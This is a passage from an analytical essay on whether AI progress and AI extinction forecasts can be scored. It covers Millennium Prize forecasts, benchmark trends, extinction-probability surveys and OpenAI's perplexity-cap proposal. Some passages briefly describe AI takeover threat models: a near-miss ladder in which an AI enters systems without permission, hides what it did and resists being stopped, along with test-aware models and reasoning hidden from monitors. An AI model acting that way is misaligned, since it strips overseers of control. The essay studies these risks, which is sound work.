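One of the panel's questions concerned the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute has offered $1 million each since 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one by the time the panel answered, in August and September 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) gives the experts' median probabilities that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, another. The last column below shows the chance of at least one more solution, with or without AI, if the past rate of one in 25 years continued.

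| By the end of | Experts' median | Past rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 9% |
| 2030 | 20% | 19% |
| 2040 | 60% | 46% |

For the first two dates, the experts' median forecasts were almost the same as an estimate that ignores AI and only counts past solutions. The experts also disagreed widely. For 2040, a quarter of them gave a probability below 30 percent and another quarter gave one above 81 percent. Those with low forecasts often cited how slowly such problems had been solved in the past, while those with high forecasts cited progress on benchmarks and a remark by the head of Google DeepMind that his company was close to solving one of the problems.

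The answer came within 15 months. Daily Baltic's *AI helps tackle Millennium Prize problems, but prizes remain unclaimed* (2026) reports that in September 2026 about 10,000 of OpenAI's agents worked for 88 hours and solved the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which concerns the distribution of prime numbers. In *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026), Alpöge describes finding it "working with Claude", Anthropic's AI model.

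The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every logical step. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Dozens of people had compiled the code, two tools had confirmed that it proved the right statement, and several independent programs had checked the reasoning.

The written rule for the panel's question requires credible reports from the Clay Mathematics Institute that AI, or people with substantial AI assistance, found a solution, so a computer check alone isn't enough. The assistance counts as substantial only if a majority of five specialists agree that the AI-assisted part was original, important and probably impossible without AI. AIAIAI.FYI's *Clay Institute says Anthropic's Riemann proof is historic* (2026) reports that the Clay Mathematics Institute won't award the prize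 until mathematicians understand the proof and broadly accept it.

However, the rule does not require an award. Some panelists had given low probabilities for 2027 because the prize has a two-year waiting period, but the question was about the solution, not the prize money.

A solution in 2026 settles all three of the panel's dates, so its forecasts get different Brier scores for the same event. Its 60 percent for 2040 gets a good score of 0.16, while its 10 percent for 2027 gets a poor 0.81. Someone defending the panel could quote the first score, and a critic could quote the second.

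Neither score shows whether the panel is well calibrated. If a well-calibrated panel gives each of ten independent events a 10 percent chance, there is a 65 percent chance that at least one will happen. People are also more likely to discuss this question than those where nothing happened. It takes roughly 25 independent questions to distinguish a forecaster whose 60 percent predictions come true 60 percent of the time from one whose 60 percent predictions come true 80 percent of the time.

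### Several surprises with one cause

Still, the Millennium question is one of several outcomes that came sooner than forecasters expected, along with the olympiad gold, the tournament's benchmarks and Cybench. These outcomes are not independent pieces of evidence.

How strongly the tournament's results favour the experts depends on whether a surprise on one measure made a surprise on the next more likely. If it didn't, each group's four probabilities can be multiplied, which gives about one in 32,000 for the superforecasters and one in 500 for the experts, a factor of 65 in the experts' favour. If a single cause, such as better reasoning in language models, decided all four outcomes, the chance of all four would be as high as the chance of the least likely one, the olympiad gold. The superforecasters gave that 2.3 percent and the experts 8.6 percent, a factor of only 3.7. The right factor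 is probably somewhere between 3.7 and 65.

Epoch AI observes that models' scores on different benchmarks rise together, perhaps because they all reflect one underlying capability. If n results have a correlation of ρ with one another, their average is worth about as much as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent results. With a correlation of 0.8, five benchmarks are worth 1.2 independent ones, and fifty are worth 1.24. Adding more benchmarks of the same kind therefore tells us almost nothing new about a forecaster. Seismologists have the same difficulty when a single large shock fills an alarm with aftershocks.

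The formula applies to people too. A median is accurate when individual errors cancel, and Murphy and colleagues note that this requires independent judgements. Experts who read the same papers and distrust the same companies will make some of the same mistakes. If their errors had a correlation of 0.3, a panel of 339 would be about as accurate as three independent experts. In the tournament, combining forecasts improved accuracy overall, but it could not correct an assumption about AI that most participants shared.

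A better test would ask about benchmark scores, revenue, electricity use, public opinion and other outcomes that depend on different factors, and would repeat the questions over several years. The 2025 survey did some of this, which made its results more informative. People who expected too little revenue also expected too much public concern, so their errors can't all have come from underestimating AI.

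### When a trend is a fair baseline

Trend extrapolation is a fair baseline when people have measured the same thing in the same way for some time, the forecast covers a short period compared with that record, and nobody has a specific reason to expect a change. Forecasts of next year's revenue or benchmark scores often meet these conditions. Someone who claims special insight into them should forecast them more accurately than a straight line drawn through the past data.

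Even a simple extrapolation can be done in more than one way. Suppose a benchmark score rises from 20 to 40 percent in a year. Adding another 20 points gives 60 percent next year, and doubling again gives 80. If the odds of solving a problem keep growing at the same rate, the result is 64 percent. A year later, the three methods give 80 percent, an impossible 160 percent and 83 percent. Whoever runs the test should choose the method and the starting date beforehand. Otherwise the baseline can be adjusted afterward, just like the forecasts it is supposed to judge.

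Extrapolation is not neutral when people disagree about whether the trend will continue. Some expect AI to speed up AI research, which would make the trend steeper. Others expect shortages of data, chips or electricity to flatten it. Assuming that the trend will continue unchanged is a third forecast, and it needs reasons as much as the other two. The no-change rule is not neutral either when an event has never happened. People who use it forecast every year that the event won't happen, so they have an excellent record until the year it does.

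Each side can still say when its curve should differ from the trend by more than the measurement error. The two curves for time horizons, one doubling every seven months and the other every four, differ by a factor of two after about nine months. If the measurement error is much smaller than that, a forecaster who expects either pace can be proved wrong in less than a year. A forecaster who expects the bend only after 2030 can agree with the trend until then, so accurate forecasts in the meantime provide almost no evidence about the bend.

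## Whether probabilities of human extinction from AI can be checked

Participants in the 2022 tournament that covered olympiad medals and benchmark scores also estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. The median estimate was 3 percent among AI experts and 0.38 percent among superforecasters, and few participants changed their minds during months of debate.

The answers varied much more than the medians show. A quarter of the AI experts gave 12 percent or more, and another quarter gave 0.25 percent or less. According to a reader's comment on *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*, the middle 90 percent of answers from experts and superforecasters ranged from about one in a million to 37 percent, even excluding the seven people who answered zero.

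Nobody can score these forecasts in the ordinary way, because no one would be left to record an extinction, and humanity's survival to the deadline can't be confirmed for another 74 years.

### Newer estimates

Several later estimates are higher. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a 2023 survey in which 1,321 AI researchers answered a question about extinction or similarly severe disempowerment. In February 2026, 59 attendees at a meeting for AI safety leaders answered a similar question. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025, since updated) reports the view of users of the forecasting website Metaculus. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its expert panel about a lesser catastrophe. *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) includes a personal estimate from Anthropic's head of alignment science.

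| Who and when | Event | Period | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, 2023 | Extinction or permanent, severe disempowerment | No deadline | 5% (median) |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | Extinction or permanent disempowerment | Before 2100 | 25% (median) |
| Metaculus users, March 2026 | Extinction or near-extinction from AI | By 2100 | About 3% |
| Expert panel, spring 2026, if AI progress is slow | AI kills over 10% of people within five years | By 2100 | 2% (median) |
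| Expert panel, spring 2026, if AI progress is rapid | The same | By 2100 | 10% (median) |
| Anthropic's head of alignment science, September 2026 | AI kills all humans | Within a decade | Over 10% |

We can't tell from these figures whether experts have become more worried since 2022, because the events, periods and respondents all differ. Averaged over each period, a 10 percent risk in a decade is about 27 times the annual risk implied by the tournament experts' 3 percent by 2100. Periods are also easy to misreport. Shendruk correctly quotes "within the next decade" but restates it as "by 2030" a few lines later.

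An estimate depends just as much on which event it covers. In a comment on the February survey, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research put the chance of an AI takeover within ten years at about 35 percent. Shlegeris mostly agreed with a colleague, Ryan Greenblatt, that a takeover would lead to human extinction about a quarter of the time, at some point in the following 300 years. Shlegeris could therefore truthfully answer about 35 percent if asked about a takeover, or about 9 percent if asked about extinction resulting from one.

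The choice of respondents may matter most. The audience at a public Harvard event on the subject answered much the same question as the AI researchers, and their median answer was between 40 and 60 percent. People who attend such events or work in AI safety tend to be worried already. They aren't necessarily wrong, since some became worried by studying the subject, but a survey can't distinguish them from those who were worried before they studied it.

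Some individuals give higher probabilities. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (Klainerman, 2026) notes that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of Google DeepMind and OpenAI, gave about 50 percent with no stated period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 percent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

### Narayanan and Kapoor's case against the numbers

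Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think governments should not rely on any of these figures. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they consider how a forecaster might convince a sceptic that a probability is right, and argue that none of the methods works for human extinction from AI.

Forecasters can estimate a probability by counting past cases, as insurers do when they estimate a driver's risk from the accidents of similar drivers. Statisticians call those similar drivers a reference class. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that no event has a perfect reference class, but they consider extinction from AI far more unusual than a war or a country leaving the euro. People have proposed animal extinctions, the industrial revolution and deadly accidents as comparisons. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that we can't learn from any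 of these whether anyone will build superintelligent AI or lose control of it.

A forecaster can also use a theory, which works for asteroids even though nobody has seen one cause a global catastrophe. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts and can extrapolate to the frequency of large ones, and data from nuclear tests help them estimate how large an impact would darken the sky and ruin the world's harvests. Forecasters have no comparable theory for AI, because the unknowns include future technology and how people will govern it.

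That leaves the forecaster's personal judgement. A good record on other questions does little to support it, since nobody would believe a successful election forecaster who claimed, without explanation, that aliens will land next year. Narayanan and Kapoor add that even a long record would not reveal a habit of exaggerating very small risks.

They conclude that governments should not use these estimates to justify restricting AI development. That conclusion depends on a political premise as well as the statistical ones, that a state should not limit people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Someone could accept all their criticism of the numbers and still think that a company building a possibly dangerous technology should have to show that it is safe.

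The tournament gives some support to their point about track records. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of long-run risks. The correlations were all close to zero and none was statistically significant, so accurate forecasters were about as worried about extinction as inaccurate ones.

But 38 questions measure skill poorly. With 169 participants, a correlation has to reach about 0.15 to be significant. Suppose the true correlation between skill and worry is 0.3, but only a fifth of the variation in scores comes from skill and the rest from luck. The observed correlation would then be about 0.3 × √0.2, or 0.13, and the study would probably miss it. The result shows that nobody can yet use short-run accuracy to choose between 3 percent and 0.38 percent, but it doesn't show that nobody ever will.

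### How many forecasts would reveal an exaggerated risk

Narayanan and Kapoor support their claim about small risks with a thought experiment. Two forecasters, F and G, answer questions whose true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 100 percent. F always gives the true probability. G does too, unless it is below 1 percent, in which case G says 1 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor say each forecaster must answer on the order of a hundred million questions before F has a 95 percent chance of the better average log score, and on the order of a trillion for the Brier score.

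These numbers are so large because F and G answer different questions. Each forecaster's average depends mostly on luck with ordinary events, such as whether a 40 percent event happened, and this luck has a far larger effect than G's habit. If both answer the same questions, they get identical scores whenever the true probability is 1 percent or more, so luck on those questions cancels and their averages differ only because of rarer events.

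Let ε be G's minimum of 0.01, and let p be a true probability below it. When the event doesn't happen, F's log score is better by about ε − p. When it does happen, F's score is worse by ln(ε/p). Averaged over all questions, including those on which they tie, F leads by ε²/4, or 0.000025, per question, and the standard deviation is about ε/2, or 0.005. If F's total lead followed a normal distribution, it would have a 95 percent chance of being positive when

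0.000025 × N = 1.645 × 0.005 × √N

which gives N ≈ 108,000. The true distribution is lopsided, because F loses a lot on each of the few rare events that happen, and allowing for this raises the figure to about 140,000. With the Brier score it is about 100,000, so the trillion was almost entirely a result of giving the forecasters different questions.

Of the 140,000 questions, only about 1,400 have a true probability below 1 percent. G gives each of those 1 percent, which implies that 14 of the events will happen, but on average only seven will. Telling seven from 14 is difficult but feasible. A tester who asked only about rare events could skip the other 138,600 questions.

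Larger exaggerations are easier to catch. If someone gives 1 percent to each of 300 independent events whose true probabilities are close to zero, probably none will happen. If the forecasts were right, the chance of that would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor are therefore wrong to call such a bias "empirically undetectable".

In practice, probabilities of human extinction from AI are still close to impossible to check. The whole tournament had only 172 questions, whereas seismologists can collect hundreds of thousands of rare-event forecasts, as they did for the Californian competition. Nobody has a similar set of forecasts for AI disasters. Even if someone did, a forecaster who was accurate about 300 smaller disasters might still be wrong about extinction.

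Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that scoring rules push estimates upwards. The log score gives an infinite penalty for assigning zero probability to something that then happens, so they think an unsure forecaster will choose the high end of the plausible range. But a proper score rewards reporting the average of that range, as they acknowledge in a footnote. Suppose a forecaster is 90 percent sure that a risk is one in 10,000 and thinks there is a 10 percent chance that it is one in ten. The weighted average is about 1 percent, roughly a hundred times the figure the forecaster thinks most likely. One percent is the right number for deciding on precautions, even though it can look exaggerated, for the same reason that the Parkfield forecast should have included the chance that its model was wrong.

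### What a number adds to a disagreement

Defenders of these estimates reply that describing the risk in words is worse than giving a number. *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (Chivers, 2026) quotes the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term. One reader might take that to mean 1 percent and another 40 percent.

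Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, who described her views as techno-optimistic because she put the probability of doom at only 15 percent. They would reserve that label for a probability about a thousand times lower, or roughly 0.015 percent. Without the number, Khan and her critics might have gone on thinking they agreed.

This is a sound reason to state probabilities, but it doesn't make any of them right. It also holds only if people mean the same event. One respondent in the *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* did not count a future as disempowerment if human preferences still had a major influence on it. Another put the chance of extinction below 10 percent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment, so the survey's median of 25 percent combines answers to somewhat different questions.

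### Uncertainty in both directions

One of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers objected that if the estimates are unreliable, they could just as easily be too low as too high. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development is "likely to increase" the risk of extinction. That forecast has no reference class, tested theory or track record either.

The reader's objection is correct, and it matters because high estimates strongly affect an average. If someone thinks one in 10,000 and one in ten are equally plausible, the ordinary average is about 5 percent. The geometric average, which multiplies the two numbers and takes the square root, is 0.3 percent. Choosing between these two respectable methods changes the answer by a factor of 16, without any new evidence about AI.

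But being uncertain about the risk doesn't settle what to do about it. The mathematician Timothy Gowers says he doesn't know how worried to be, yet he supports research on AI safety. He reasons in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026) that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million. The multiplication is right, but nobody can measure such a small reduction in a probability that people place anywhere from one in a million to 37 percent. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that such arithmetic can justify almost anything, because the stakes are so large that even an invented probability outweighs every ordinary drawback.

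### Reference classes and their wide ranges

Reference classes for extinction from AI exist, but none fits well. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* collects several and estimates what each would imply over 50 years.

| Reference class | Lowest | Highest | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species that died out after a much more intelligent or capable one appeared | 0 | 67% | 6.7% |
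| Known threats to humanity, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0 | 0.056% | 0.005% |
| Earlier inventions that seemed threatening | 0.61% | 6.3% | 3.9% |
| Harmful incidents with existing AI systems | 0 | 0.10% | 0.07% |

These estimates of the chance of human extinction from AI by 2070 range from one in 10,000 to one in six. The answer depends mainly on whether superhuman AI is more like a new species, an asteroid or a new machine, which was the original disagreement.

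The third row shows how much the result can depend on the method. No invention has ever caused human extinction, so a simple count would give zero. Freitas-Groff avoided this with a standard statistical assumption that amounts to adding half an extinction and half a survival to the record. After n threatening inventions and no extinctions, the estimated chance for the next one is

0.5 / (n + 1)

The estimated probability of extinction is 6.25 percent if seven inventions count as threatening, and 0.61 percent if 81 do. The estimate therefore depends largely on someone's judgment about which inventions to count. The record of zero human extinctions is also weaker evidence than it looks, because no one would be alive to record one.

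Still, the exercise is a partial answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection. A range from one in 10,000 to one in six is far too wide to settle a policy debate, but it gives some reason to doubt estimates of both zero and near-certainty. Freitas-Groff recommends the figures only as a starting point.

### Scoring the steps before a catastrophe

Although no one can score a forecast of human extinction, people can check forecasts of events that might come before it. In a survey in May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that AI would cause an event killing at least 50 people or doing $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert gave 62 percent, the median superforecaster 70 percent and the public 35 percent. Experts also gave a one-in-four chance that such an event, if it happened, would come by 2031. Multiplying the experts' two medians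 gives about a 16 percent chance of such an event by 2031, a forecast that people can check in five years.

Forecasting a smaller AI disaster would be a useful test of who understands AI accidents, but the result might be weak evidence about extinction. Suppose such a disaster would occur first in 90 percent of the futures that end in extinction, and would also occur in 60 percent of the futures that don't. If the disaster happened, someone who had put the risk of extinction at 3 percent should raise that estimate to 4.4 percent. A superforecaster could make a similar adjustment and stay far below the experts.

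People may not even agree on whether new evidence should raise or lower the estimate. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities* gives the example of a new AI model that finds many unknown security flaws. Someone who expects AI to escape human control will see abilities growing faster than safeguards and raise the estimate, while someone who expects governments to respond to warnings may see a useful warning and lower it. The essay also argues that years without a catastrophe can't settle the disagreement, because people with either view would expect them.

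That argument is too strong as a general rule, because it depends on when each person expects the danger. Williams' reported 70 percent within three years implies a 30 percent chance of survival. If three years passed without regulation or a slowdown and everyone was still alive, the odds against that forecast, relative to a forecast of almost no risk, would grow by a factor of about 3.3. The same outcome after ten years would raise the odds against a 10 percent forecast for that period by a factor of only 1.1. Survivors can never observe an extinction, so this test can only count against alarming forecasts.

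Forecasters can make their disagreement easier to examine by saying in advance how much, and in which direction, particular observations would change their estimates. The institute's panel has done some of this by estimating the risk of catastrophe separately for slow progress (2 percent) and rapid progress (10 percent). If those were the only two possibilities, someone who accepted both estimates and thought rapid progress had a 20 percent chance would put the overall risk at 3.6 percent. At a 60 percent chance of rapid progress, it would be 6.8 percent. By the end of 2030 everyone should know roughly which kind of progress occurred, so the probability given to rapid progress can be tested, but the 2 and 10 percent estimates can't be tested this way.

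### Looking for AI's small earthquakes

Seismologists also have to estimate the rate of earthquakes too rare for anyone to have recorded locally, and one way is to extrapolate from smaller ones. If a region has ten earthquakes of magnitude 5 or more a year and Gutenberg and Richter's b is 1, it should have one of magnitude 8 or more about every hundred years. If b is really 0.9 or 1.1, the interval becomes about 50 or 200 years, so the estimate is off by a factor of two but still usable.

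Another way is to pool records from similar regions. If earthquakes of a given size strike each of 50 similar regions once in a thousand years, one will strike somewhere among them about every 20 years, so a few decades of worldwide records can reveal a danger that no single region's records would show. Extrapolation breaks down near the largest earthquake that the local faults can produce, and pooling misleads if the regions are less alike than they seem.

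Recorded AI incidents are the obvious substitute for small earthquakes, and people already react to them. IST's *Safety Takes a Back Seat* reports a 2026 survey in which 61 percent of national security leaders thought the probability of an AI-caused catastrophe had reached the threshold they would set for continuing to push for American leadership in AI. Lead author Mariami Tkeshelashvili said several cybersecurity incidents involving a loss of control of leading AI models happened after the survey closed and would surely have influenced the results. Nobody has established how much those incidents should have changed the respondents' answers.

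Freitas-Groff tried to work this out from the frequency of serious AI incidents and various assumptions about how severity is distributed. This is where the fourth row of the table comes from, and Freitas-Groff describes the fit as tenuous and poor. A simple version shows why. Suppose the share of fatal incidents that kill at least x people is

x^(−α)

where a smaller α means that very deadly incidents are more common. Going from one death to eight billion takes almost ten steps, each a multiplication by ten, compared with three steps from magnitude 5 to magnitude 8. After a thousand fatal incidents, the chance that one would have killed everyone is about 1.1 percent if α is 0.5, and about one in eight million if α is 1. Incident records would have to pin down α very precisely to be of any use, and the curve would have to hold far beyond anything observed.

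There is little reason to expect counts of AI incidents to help estimate the chance of a takeover in the way that counts of small earthquakes help estimate how often large ones occur. A large earthquake is the same kind of event as a small one, on a longer stretch of fault. A more harmful version of a chatbot's dangerous medical advice or a driverless car's fatal crash would not be a takeover, which would need an AI system that can act against people's wishes and resist correction. Pooling such incidents with security breaches would mix different kinds of events, like adding landslides to an earthquake catalogue. Records of AI incidents are also incomplete. Seismometers detect earthquakes automatically, whereas many AI incidents become known only if a company notices and discloses them.

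Near misses might work better if investigators classified them by how far events had gone rather than by the damage they did. An AI system might break a rule, then enter another system without permission, then hide what it had done, and then keep operating after people tried to stop it. Investigators could count how often each step led to the next, provided they also recorded how many tasks the systems had performed. Forecasters could then predict the next year's counts and be scored on their predictions.

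Near-miss records would still not cover the last steps to extinction. Suppose the records gave the probability of reaching the final observed step to within a factor of two, but the chance of going from there to extinction could be anywhere between 0.1 and 50 percent. The overall estimate would then be uncertain by a factor of a thousand, with nearly all of the uncertainty coming from the unobserved steps. Even if the records never produced a reliable probability of extinction, they could be useful for showing whether the danger was growing and which safeguards were failing.

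### Risks that remain when the estimate fails

An estimate that nobody can check against outcomes deserves little weight, whether it is 10 percent or one in a million. But discarding all the estimates doesn't mean the risk is zero, just as discrediting Giuliani's predictions didn't mean L'Aquila was safe.

The exact probability hardly matters for some decisions. Under the cost-loss rule, a cheap precaution against a very large loss is worth taking even if the lowest serious estimates are right. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and their reader sensibly added that the policies should also help if the risk is high.

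Expensive measures, such as halting AI development, are harder to judge. Suppose a policy would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth. With 8.2 billion people alive, it would save 82,000 lives on average if the risk is one in 10,000, about 3 million if it is 0.38 percent and about 25 million if it is 3 percent. If the policy instead raised the risk by a tenth, as Narayanan and Kapoor fear restrictions might, it would cause the same number of deaths on average. Whether a policy raises or lowers the risk can therefore matter more than which of the three estimates is right.

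A single probability of extinction can't answer that question, and it may mislead. Another of Narayanan and Kapoor's readers imagined a large asteroid that people were certain to deflect. The probability of a collision would be close to zero, but cancelling the deflection on those grounds would be absurd. In the same way, a forecaster who gives a low estimate for AI may already be assuming strong safeguards, and one who gives a high estimate may be assuming none. A forecaster who wants to inform policy should give one probability with the proposed measure and another without it. Nobody could score that pair of numbers directly either, but the reasons for the difference between them could include testable claims, such as how often outside inspectors find dangerous behaviour that a company's own tests missed.

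## How AI progress differs from earthquakes as a thing to forecast

Small AI incidents are a poor substitute for small earthquakes, and a critic could even argue that seismology is the wrong field to learn from. Unlike the process that causes earthquakes, AI progress is fast and can change in response to what people say about it. It lacks stable scales of measurement like those seismologists use. Seismologists may also have failed at a much harder problem than the one AI forecasters face. These objections are serious, but they don't all affect the same rules.

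### Events that happen once

The Californian testing centre could score its daily models on 597 earthquakes, but there will be only one first time that an AI system matches a leading company's research staff, and by then it will be too late to use the result to choose a forecaster. The usual remedy is to pool forecasts of many different milestones, as the expert panels do, and hope that skill at one carries over to the others.

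The process behind AI milestones also changes quickly. The plates that load the San Andreas fault move at nearly the same speed from one century to the next, so old earthquake records are still useful. AI's pace seems to have changed twice in about five years. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, began rising 90 percent faster in April 2024. Progress in Anthropic's models then sped up by a factor of about 1.9 from October 2025.

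People disagree about the second change, which METR attributed mostly to AI. The blogger nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* that the 2024 acceleration came from OpenAI's models, and that Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025. Anthropic may have benefited later from the same training method, large-scale reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. In that case, its progress should now be steady at the faster pace, but if AI is speeding up its own development, progress should keep accelerating.

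Two changes in five years is a rate of 0.4 a year. If they come at random, the chance of at least one more in the next two years is 1 − e^(−0.8), or 55 percent. If nostalgebraist is right that the two were one change, the chance is 33 percent. Both figures are crude, but a margin of error drawn around the current trend leaves out the possibility of another change.

These differences weaken the case for demanding a long record of forecasting the same kind of event under the same conditions, because hardly any AI forecaster could have one. Forecasters must still commit to a forecast before the event, which they can do for one event as easily as for hundreds.

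### Steady trends that seismologists don't have

AI forecasters have several measures that rise steadily as AI becomes more capable, whereas seismologists have never found a quantity that rises steadily before a large earthquake. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* cites Epoch AI's estimate that the best score on its index rises by 16.6 points a year. METR's time horizons have been doubling about every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

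In December 2026, Anthropic published scores on its own version of Epoch AI's index, which allow a rough check of the 16.6 figure. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the release, lists them. The table adds 16.6 points a year to the score of an early 2025 model.

| Starting model | Starting score | Trend's forecast for November 2026 | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
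| OpenAI's o3, April 2025 | 149 | 175 | 176.4 (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 140.5 | 170 | 179.4 (Claude Fable 5.2) |

The trend was about one point too low for OpenAI and about ten points too low for Anthropic, which is seven months of progress at the trend's pace. By comparison, the Parkfield earthquake came more than eleven years after the forecast's deadline. The check makes the trend look a little more accurate than it was, because Epoch AI probably knew some of these scores when it fitted the line. The two versions of the index also differ, and Anthropic tested its own models with its best internal settings but OpenAI's with public ones.

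A steady trend can still stop being informative. Computing power was long the obvious thing to extrapolate, since larger training runs produced better models. But 机器之心 reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, the level at which Californian and New York law begins to treat a model as a frontier model. Better algorithms had compensated for the lower computing power.

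The failure of earthquake prediction is therefore no evidence that AI forecasting must fail. This difference weakens the case for adopting seismologists' pessimism but strengthens the case for testing forecasts against baselines, as they do. A trend that comes within a point over 19 months is a strong baseline, and anyone who claims special insight into AI should have to beat it.

### Benchmarks that wear out

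Earthquake magnitude reflects a physical quantity, the energy released. Different magnitude scales can give values a few tenths apart, but seismologists can still compare earthquakes that happened decades apart.

AI benchmarks often stay useful for only a year or two. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the example of a test in which AI systems try to reproduce the results of research papers. They succeeded about 20 percent of the time in 2024 and scored close to the maximum fifteen months later. METR has had to add much longer tasks to its own set. Its November report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also states that capabilities "are getting harder to measure".

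A benchmark near its maximum can make steady progress look like a slowdown. Suppose a model's odds of solving a typical problem start at even and triple every year. Its score rises from 50 percent to 75, 90, 96 and 99. The yearly gain shrinks from 25 points to about two, even though the odds still triple. A sceptic could cite these scores as evidence that progress had stalled, while an optimist could switch to a harder benchmark and report a surge.

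Lewis (2026) argues in *General capability* that no existing measure of AI ability has units of equal size, as a thermometer does. If so, "twice as fast" has no single meaning until the forecaster specifies a scale. A forecaster can still predict a score on a specific test, but a claim about general capability needs evidence from more than one test.

The choice of test can move a forecast by years. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares time horizons estimated from benchmarks with those that OpenAI and Google measured on their own staff's work. At an 80 percent success rate, the benchmark figures are 33 times OpenAI's and 41 times Google's. If the gap stayed constant at 33 times, AI would reach a given horizon in real work about 20 months later, at the recent pace. But Naam also finds that from June to October, OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly than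 the extrapolations. If that continues, the delay will keep growing.

AI models have made real progress on tasks that a computer can check, but that progress may be a poor guide to how well they do on tasks that need judgement. In one of METR's newer tasks, Newsroom America reports, models were asked to design new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

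Written resolution criteria matter more for AI forecasts because the measures of AI progress are unstable. An earthquake forecaster has to name a magnitude scale and a catalogue, but an AI forecaster should also say which version of a test counts and what will replace it if models reach the top score before the deadline.

### Perplexity as a speed limit

In late 2026 OpenAI proposed a measure that might wear out more slowly. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, argued that AI companies should compare their models by perplexity, or how well a model predicts text it has not seen. The usual figure is log-perplexity, also called loss, which is the log score from earthquake forecasting averaged over a long text:

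log-perplexity = −(1/N) × Σ ln(p)

Here N is the number of word fragments in the text, and p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next. A lower score is better, and a model that always gave the right fragment a 50 percent chance would score 0.69. Developers can measure this score after pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, and before reinforcement learning.

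Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wanted companies to adopt common limits on loss and other measures, and not to cross a limit until they could understand and monitor their models well enough. On 30 November OpenAI's chief executive and president backed the idea. They did not say where the first limit should be, who would check it, or what would happen to a company that broke it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*).

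Four days later Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, replied for Anthropic. Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but a poor basis for a limit, because it takes no account of reinforcement learning. OpenAI's own models show the problem:

| Model | Log-perplexity | Score on Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
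| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.89 would have stopped GPT-4.5 and let through o3, which was considerably more capable.

Ivanov estimated how much progress such a limit would leave unaffected. Across 19 openly available models, performance at a given perplexity improved about half as fast as the performance of the best open models (95 percent interval 35 to 75 percent). If the same holds for the leading companies' models, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of progress. The slowdown might be smaller, because companies that could no longer improve pretraining would put more effort into other ways of improving their models.

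Kaplan's second objection was that companies could make their loss look worse with almost no downside, for instance by changing the last stage of pretraining. Customers don't pay for a good loss score. Ivanov gives the extreme example of a model that never produces the letter Z. It could be very capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it assigns zero probability to a letter that does occur in text. Seismologists don't have this problem, because no one adjusts an earthquake's magnitude to mislead them.

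Kaplan also feared that a cap would push companies towards heavier reinforcement learning, in which one badly designed reward can teach a model bad behaviour. The evidence was an automated audit of four Claude models from the same generation, in which misbehaviour scores fell from 3.19 for the smallest model to 2.67 for the largest. This evidence is weak, as Kaplan partly admitted, because the largest model was also the most aware that it was being tested. OpenAI has the opposite worry, that stronger pretraining lets models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so monitors can't read it.

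Pretraining loss and capability indexes give different pictures of how fast AI is improving. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found that OpenAI's loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Capability indexes show no comparable jump. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a more ordinary explanation as the null hypothesis, which is that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years and then applied two years of ordinary research and unused computing power at once.

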